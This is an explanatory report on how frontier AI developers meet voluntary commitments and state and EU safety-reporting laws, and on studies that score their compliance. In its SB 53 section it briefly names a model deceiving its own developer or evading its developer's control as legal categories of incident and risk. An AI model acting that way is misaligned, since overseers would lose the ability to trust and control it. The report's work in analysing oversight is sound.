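# How AI developers comply with voluntary and lightly enforced safety reporting duties

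## The duties, who owes them and when

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023 governments have collected promises from these companies to tell outsiders which dangers they test for, what the tests found and what has gone wrong. More recently, governments have also passed laws requiring such disclosures. Most of these duties require a company to produce a plan, a report or a notice. None of the instruments described below requires a company to get a government's approval before it releases a model.

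Much of the vocabulary comes from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A *safety framework*, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a model reaches a danger threshold. A *system card*, or model card, describes what one model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards surround it. A developer keeps one framework and revises it from time to time, but writes a new system card for each major model. American state laws call the per-model document a transparency report, and California and New York accept a system card in its place if the card contains the required items.

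### Promises, codes and light duties

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. The White House collected such promises in July 2023. The law firm Jones Day's note from the following week, *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), describes them as non-binding.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. However, the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not it has signed. Signing makes compliance easier to prove. A signatory can point to its adherence to the code, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission an adequate alternative means of meeting the same articles. The Commission must also take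 commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine. Lawyers often class codes and voluntary commitments together as *soft law*, meaning texts that steer conduct without binding anyone, but that label obscures the binding duties behind the European code.

A *light duty* is a legal obligation that calls mainly for documents or notices and carries small or rarely applied penalties. The three American state laws impose duties of this kind. In California, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million are liable for the maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of that threshold. The AI Act carries heavier penalties, with fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

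### What "compliance" can mean

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and posts its system card on 22 March. If the duty was to publish at release, the card is three weeks late. Whether it is adequate depends on its contents. A card that reports no tests for dangerous capabilities may satisfy a promise to "publish a report" without giving readers the information it was meant to provide. Another developer might skip a test that its own framework requires, then post a full card on the day of release. It would have met its duty to publish without following its framework.

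So a developer can publish a document that is late or inadequate, or that its staff don't follow, and existence, timing, adequacy and conduct each need their own evidence. Anyone can check online whether a document exists, and dated archive copies usually show when it appeared. Judging adequacy requires a standard, and reasonable people will disagree about how strict it should be. Conduct is the hardest to check because information about which tests staff ran and what managers did with the results mostly stays inside the company. A claim that a developer "complied with its commitments" is therefore vague unless the speaker specifies which of the four they mean. Effectiveness is a separate question, since a developer could satisfy all four and still release a dangerous model, or publish late about a harmless one.

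SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" and, as a separate violation, one that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a framework with a very high danger threshold meets the requirement to cover thresholds as well as one with a low threshold does. Because the act holds a developer to its own framework, a developer that promises less also has fewer commitments it could violate.

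### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | What developers must produce | By whom | When | For whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Reports on capabilities, limits and suitable uses, alongside promises on testing and security | Seven companies in July 2023, eight more in September | From signing | Mainly the public | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Safety framework for severe risks; information on how the company carries it out | Sixteen companies at first, others later | Framework by the AI summit in France, February 2025 | The public; more detail for trusted actors such as home governments | None |
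| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold; framework; model report; serious incident reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; the code's own terms apply to signatories | Notice within two weeks; model report normally by release. Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office, with limited publication | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
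| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | All frontier developers for basic reports and incidents; large ones for the rest | In force since 1 January 2026; report by release; incidents within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement (registration) | As in California; registration for large developers | In effect from 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
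| Illinois SB 315 | Framework; transparency report; incident reports; disclosure statement; independent audit | Mostly large developers; incident reports from all frontier developers | In effect from 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours; audits from 2028 | The public; state emergency agency; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Six technology companies | Signed 29 September 2026 | Each company's own board and auditor | None |

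### The voluntary texts

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments range from security testing to watermarks on AI-generated audio and images. The one closest to a reporting duty is a commitment to publish reports on a system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, as summarized by the trade association CDIA.

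The Seoul commitments are narrower and more exact. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, including American, Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which sets one firm deadline: each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and describe the steps it would follow if a model met them. "In the extreme", the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold.

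Several clauses leave companies room for judgment. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company makes that judgment itself. Its approach "may evolve" if it explains the change publicly. The commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and set no computing-power threshold, so a signatory that has fallen behind its rivals could argue that none of its current models counts.

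President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It deals with how a company supervises itself, unlike most of the other instruments here, which centre on reporting to someone else.

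### The European duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American states' figure, so the Act can cover models that the state laws don't. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

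The code of practice sets out how signatories meet these general duties. A signatory writes a framework and, for each covered model, a model report, and sends both to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models. The signatory also gives a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so an outsider who finds no European model report on a company's website cannot conclude that the company never wrote one.

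### California's two classes of developer

SB 53 classifies developers by revenue as well as computing power. A *large frontier developer* is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Any other developer above the 10^26 threshold is simply a frontier developer and has considerably fewer duties.

The smaller class must publish only basic product information, none of it about danger. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the developer must post its web address, a means of contact, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Frontier developers of either class must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. These incidents are a legal category covering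 deaths, catastrophic harms and certain deceptions by a model against its own developer. If an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Neither class may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

A large developer owes all of that and must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model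 will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A start-up with revenue of $400 million that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has the same duty to report an incident as larger developers, but the act provides no civil penalty if it fails to report. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and recover their legal fees.

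A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can release the report and the model at the same time, and the law guarantees nobody a chance to read the report first. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. *Internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company, requires no transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Those summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from public records requests. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify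 the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. The lists of topics match, but a Californian framework "describes how" a developer "approaches" them, whereas New York's codified law, *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (New York State Legislature, 2026), requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. This might make it slightly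 easier for New York's regulator to challenge a vague framework.

The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, an Assembly text of the amendments, sets out the larger differences, which are in reporting and enforcement. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot wait for an investigation to finish. It needs the regulator's agreement for any alternative to quarterly internal-use summaries. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its points of contact. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed. The regulator can also add reporting requirements by rule, a power that California's act does not give its emergency office.

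The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, will run the scheme and opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, so someone will at least be able to comment on whether they are adequate. On 17 November the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

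Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in mid-2026. It follows the same pattern. Incident reports are due to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, and disclosure statements are due from 1 January 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalty figures in the table come from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an anonymous internal channel for employees, with monthly updates, as one way Illinois goes beyond California, but California's SB 53 already requires this of large developers. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

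Illinois requires an independent audit, which California and New York do not. A large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the act's framework requirements, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that the processes work as intended. Until 2028, evidence on conduct under all three state laws will come mainly from the developers themselves, their employees and investigations by the attorneys general.

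## Scoring companies against their promises

When AI companies made their promises to the White House in 2023, nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what the companies had published about themselves. They covered the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

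### From eight promises to 480 judgements

The commitments fill three pages and don't state what would count as keeping them. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children and advancing privacy. Wang and colleagues therefore split each commitment into *indicators*, which are yes-or-no questions based on phrases in the text. One commitment covers the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. For this commitment, the indicators ask whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it for their jobs. The other commitments yielded between two and seven questions each, bringing the total to 30 questions and, across sixteen companies, 480 judgements.

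Wang and colleagues gave a company a point on a criterion if they found a company document, available by 31 December 2024, that was enough to show the company had met it, and a zero otherwise. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, reasoning that this let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

The researchers first looked for the documents in each company's main publications, such as blog posts, model cards, research papers and usage policies. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each of the 480 pairs, and read the sources it returned. Two of the four authors scored every pair separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and all four discussed any disagreements. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

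The standard question was what a company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which was about six months before any company signed. A company could therefore earn a point for something it was already doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a progress report, partly so that readers can tell whether a promise changed what a company did.

### What the companies scored

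The sixteen companies scored 53.3 percent on average, or 256 out of 480 points in total. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had only five months between signing and the cut-off.

The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other companies. Early signatories also scored higher than later ones, but this is nearly the same finding, since six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, no better than Adobe or Stability AI, which signed in September. That one case suggests that signing early didn't matter much by itself.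 It's also not clear that Forum membership caused the higher scores. Forum members build the kind of model that the promises were written for, while some of the other signatories mostly don't develop models.

| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
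| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find failures) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Companies averaged 64 percent on public reporting, the commitment closest to the duties that California and New York later wrote into law, but scores varied widely between items. In Wang and colleagues' full score grid, all sixteen companies report what their models can do and fifteen report inappropriate uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), or 31 percent, report safety evaluations, the item a safety regulator would care about most. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces, which seems right, since a capabilities report is also an advertisement.

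Information sharing shows a similar pattern. All sixteen signatories earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues counted only non-public information for this point, and they found no evidence that companies shared any through the consortium.

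The published versions of the paper give different figures. The overall mean is 52 percent on the journal's web page, 54 percent in the abstract of the linked article, and 53.3 percent in the results section, which matches the score grid. The gap is larger for model weights, where the abstract gives 17 percent and the results section gives 22.9 percent. Palantir's score explains this gap. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero on this commitment, but the grid gives it all three points, which raises the total from 8 out of 48 to 11 out of 48. According to the text, no company got full marks, so 17 percent is the figure that fits the rest of the article. Whether the error is in the text or the grid, it changes Palantir's own total by ten percentage points and the overall mean by less than one.

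### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. Companies also have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this information private, since a detailed public account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief.

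It's possible to work out how much this matters. Let *n* be the number of indicators, *s* the number that a company has shown it meets, and *u* the number on which its conduct is undisclosed. If it secretly fails every undisclosed indicator, its true compliance is *s/n*. If it secretly meets all of them, its true compliance is *(s + u)/n*. So

*s/n ≤ true compliance ≤ (s + u)/n*

and the width of the range is *u/n*, the undisclosed share.

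Apple scored 4 points out of 30. Six of its 26 zeros are on indicators for public reporting, where failing to publish a report is itself the breach, so these are real failures, assuming that the researchers didn't overlook a document. For the other 20, Apple hasn't disclosed whether it complied. Its true compliance therefore lies between 4/30 and 24/30, or 13.3 and 80.0 percent. Treating all 26 zeros as undisclosed would raise the upper bound to 100 percent and make the score nearly useless.

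OpenAI earned 25 points. Two of its five zeros are for public reporting, because the researchers didn't credit it with reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses, so its range is 83.3 to 93.3 percent. OpenAI kept more of its promises than Apple, even if Apple gets every benefit of the doubt and OpenAI gets none. We can't rank OpenAI and Anthropic this way. Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting, so its range is 80.0 to 100 percent, which includes all of OpenAI's.

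Across the sixteen companies, 40 of the 224 zeros concern public reporting. Average compliance is therefore between 53.3 percent, if all the zeros are failures, and 91.7 percent, if only those 40 are. Zeros for rewards to outsiders who report flaws should also count as failures, since a reward that nobody can find out about attracts no reports. That lowers the upper limit to 87.3 percent. These ranges are calculated from the paper's published scores and do not appear in the paper.

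The range is still wide. The study establishes that companies had publicly demonstrated about half of what they promised, so headlines such as "companies keep half their promises" are not a fair reading of it. The difference between keeping a promise and publicly demonstrating it is especially large for weight security, because a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing would get the same zero as one with no security.

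The lower limit is less reliable than the formula suggests, because the scoring takes companies' claims at face value. A company that exaggerates in a blog post still gets the point. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company did something else that worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

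### How far the scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. That figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If each scorer ignored the evidence and said yes at random 53.3 percent of the time, they would both say yes in 0.533 × 0.533 = 28.4 percent of cases and both say no in 0.467 × 0.467 = 21.8 percent, so they would agree about half the time.

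A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, asks how much of the possible improvement over luck the scorers achieved:

*(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51*

Their agreement was therefore about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect agreement). By a common rule of thumb this is moderate, and "substantial" agreement starts at around 0.6. This calculation is also not in the paper. It assumes that each scorer answered yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores, but the result barely changes if both answered yes 40 or 60 percent of the time.

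The disagreement came to 117 judgements, or about seven per company, and each judgement is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished in that order, each one indicator ahead of the next. Reading a few documents differently could easily change that order. The gap between Forum members and the rest is about ten indicators per company, which random disagreement is very unlikely to produce.

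A consistent bias is more worrying. Wang and colleagues attribute disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and differences in how much detail companies publish. A company with a large policy staff writes more, which raises the chance that some sentence will satisfy an indicator. Having all four authors discuss the disputed cases makes the final scores more consistent, but it wouldn't remove a bias they all shared.

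Companies also interpret the commitments themselves. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. Salesforce counted a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws towards its commitments, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. Each company had done something real, but not quite what it had promised, and the commitments' loose wording makes such disputes hard to settle.

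### Promises that did not fit the company

The highest average, 92 percent for watermarking, is partly an artefact of the scoring. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks, but eight of them did so only because they develop no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. Excluding the 32 watermarking judgements for those eight lowers the overall mean from 53.3 to 50.0 percent. The effect on a single company can be larger. A company with eleven points, four of them for watermarking despite having no such models, would fall from 36.7 to 26.9 percent.

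Wang and colleagues treated model weights the opposite way. They acknowledge that the commitment made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models, yet they gave those companies zeros when they found no documents. A duty that didn't apply therefore raised a company's score in one place and lowered it in another. A "not applicable" option would have fixed this, but companies would then have been scored out of different totals.

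The scope of the promises is a deeper problem. Those made in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024. This simplification is sensible, but, as with the Seoul commitments, a July signatory whose models never overtook the leaders could argue that its promises had required very little of it.

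Scoring also requires choosing how to weight the commitments. The total gives each indicator equal weight, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for outside reports, which has two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49 percent, and OpenAI would still come first and Apple last.

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should write commitments more precisely, tailor them to the companies that sign and require evidence that the public can check. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an earlier journalistic check, several people defended the commitments as a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation. That may well be a good reason to start with loose promises, but it doesn't help anyone who later has to decide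 whether a company kept them.

### Whether companies are becoming more open

Researchers have now run the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times, so in principle it can show a trend, which a single round of scoring can't. ("Foundation model" is an academic term for a general-purpose model that others build on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, safety tests, usage policies and effects on the world. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this paper and the White House study.

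This index measures disclosure for its own sake, so it mostly avoids the problem of the ambiguous zero. A company that keeps its energy use secret fails the indicator on energy use, whatever the true number is. But a high score is weak evidence that a company is safe or keeps its promises. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, but had scored only 53.3 percent on the White House commitments. The five Forum members in the index, which had topped the White House ranking, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank and have little reason to go further. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14.

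The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, nearly back to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from companies disclosing less, because the scoring also changed. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and low scores from new companies reduce the average even if the other companies' scores stay the same.

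Newcomers explain only part of the headline drop. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Their average loss is 15.5 points, nearly as large as the headline drop. The rewritten questions may account for some of these losses. The test changed so much that a two-point fall is no evidence that Amazon became more secretive. Mistral's 37-point fall is hard to attribute to the test alone, because other companies took the same test and their scores barely changed.

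The evidence is clearest when a company stops publishing information it used to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. A proper measure of the trend would score the same companies in both years, using only the questions that both editions share.

The earlier improvement should be read with the same caution. The average score rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024, but the researchers had also changed their method. In 2023 they gathered public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. The request evidently made a difference, as companies responded by making new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 some important companies sent no report, and the researchers compiled the evidence on six of the thirteen companies, including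 Anthropic, by hand. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to submit a report.

### Grades from a panel

A yes-or-no indicator can show whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, but not whether employees would dare to use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess quality of this kind. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index's fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

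Anthropic scored 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral scored below 1, with Mistral last at 0.33.

The panel saw investigative journalism, models' results on other organisations' safety tests, and other evidence that Wang and colleagues had excluded by design. Meta's written whistleblowing policy, for example, got reasonable marks, but the institute noted that the company was undermining it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. The panel could also judge the quality of a company's safety framework and mark down companies that had weakened their pledges to pause development, both of which a count of published documents would miss.

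Readers can't retrace how the panel got from the evidence to the grades, because the experts gave each indicator whatever weight they thought it deserved and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An outsider can check the White House study for errors in the grid and work out how far the scorers agreed. But no one outside the panel can recalculate a score of 2.66, or tell whether the seven experts agreed closely or differed by two full grades.

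A company's score also depends partly on whether it answers the institute's survey. The institute sent each company 35 questions to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. These five also had the highest scores, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Companies that take safety seriously may be more likely to reply, but replying also supplies evidence that the institute lacks for other companies, and it is itself one of the 37 indicators. This was the first time xAI didn't reply, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The published scores don't show how much of that drop was due to not replying rather than to its conduct.

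The institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The grades are also a poor measure of compliance, because a company could keep all its promises and still get a low grade, though that is reasonable for an index of safety. Some indicators do track commitments, including those made in Seoul. But companies also get credit for endorsing a public call, from October 2025, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and no company had promised any government that it would endorse this.

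### Asking companies directly and testing them

A researcher who can't find a document can write to the company. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories of the White House commitments and of a separate accord on AI in elections to describe what they had done. It suggested that they go through the numbered commitments one by one. Google did so, while Amazon replied twelve days after the deadline with several paragraphs on its general approach to responsible AI.

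The replies are revealing because each company knew the question and could choose its best material. On information sharing with companies and governments, Google listed its support for a public research programme, its signature of the Seoul commitments, and its contributions to an industry guide, a safety benchmark and a competition to find harmful images. None of these involves telling a government something non-public about a dangerous capability. Wang and colleagues gave Google a zero on sharing with government because they found no document showing it. Google's reply makes that zero a little more credible, though Google might have shared findings in confidence.

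Amazon's letter had a long passage on security, which the commitment about model weights covers, but it discussed encrypting customers' data and never mentioned Amazon's own weights. The letter also left out things that Amazon had done. It did not mention publishing reports on a model's capabilities and limits, although Wang and colleagues had found enough documents to give Amazon six points out of seven on that commitment. An omission from a letter can result from a press office's haste, so the best evidence comes from reading a company's replies alongside its publications.

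According to Wang and colleagues, Melissa Heikkilä had tried the same approach for *MIT Technology Review* a year after the first companies signed. Six of the seven original signatories answered her. She found more evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The later scores match her findings on watermarking and outside reporting of flaws, but red-teaming scored well below both information sharing and public reporting.

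Letters have the same limit as every method so far because they still rely on companies to describe themselves. The Brennan Center states in its analysis of the elections accord, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), that its researchers assumed good faith and accepted the companies' written claims as truthful without independently verifying them.

Outsiders can test some promises directly instead of relying on a company's own description. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* (2024) examined how companies take in reports of security holes and model flaws, and used test reports to check whether the process worked. As of February 2024, Google scored 20 out of 20, Anthropic 13, Cohere 12, Adobe and Amazon 6 each, and IBM 5.

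These results don't closely match the White House scores. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon and Adobe half marks on outside reporting of flaws and gave Cohere none, yet Cohere did twice as well as either of them in the test. The two exercises took place ten months apart and measured somewhat different things. The White House text calls for rewards, and a company can handle reports well without paying anyone. But a researcher can learn more about whether a warning would reach the right person by sending one than by reading the company's policy. This method only works for duties that an outsider can trigger, so it can't show who has access to a company's model weights or whether the company told a government about a dangerous result.

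## Publishing a safety framework by the deadline

Anyone can look for a safety framework on a company's website, so outsiders can check whether a company has met this duty more easily than they can check most of the White House promises. The company is also supposed to prepare by deciding what it will test for, and how it will respond to a bad result, before it has a dangerous model and a release date to meet.

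The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, almost nine months after the original sixteen companies signed. Four more companies signed later, making twenty in all, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

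### Who published and who didn't

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because neither had published a framework of the kind the commitments describe. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

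An earlier copy of METR's list has eleven companies with a framework and seven without. It still shows OpenAI's first framework, which OpenAI replaced on 15 April 2025, so it dates from the first weeks after the summit. Of the seven, only NVIDIA had published a framework by December. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), of the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, name the same six companies without one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They were still checking their sources in March 2026, so six of the seven companies that had no framework soon after the summit still had none a year later.

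Some of the six might reply that their models aren't advanced enough for the commitments to apply. A company that takes this view could publish a paragraph explaining it, which would at least let readers distinguish an exemption from a missed deadline.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published a report card on the original sixteen companies as the deadline passed. Its 19 February announcement, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), was harsher than METR's count. It concluded that most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every component of the promise. Meta had published a framework on 3 February, a week early, while Mistral had published none. Both companies fail a test that requires every component, so the Midas Project's conclusion and METR's count can both be right.

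### xAI's draft

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is hard to classify. In February 2025 it published a framework marked as a draft, which METR included in its early count with that label attached. The final version came out on 20 August 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). If a draft satisfies the commitment, xAI published in the month of the deadline. If it doesn't, xAI was more than six months late, and METR's early count drops from eleven to ten.

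A draft framework is better than none, but a company can remove its thresholds before finalizing it, as xAI did. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's February draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July, before finalizing the framework, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

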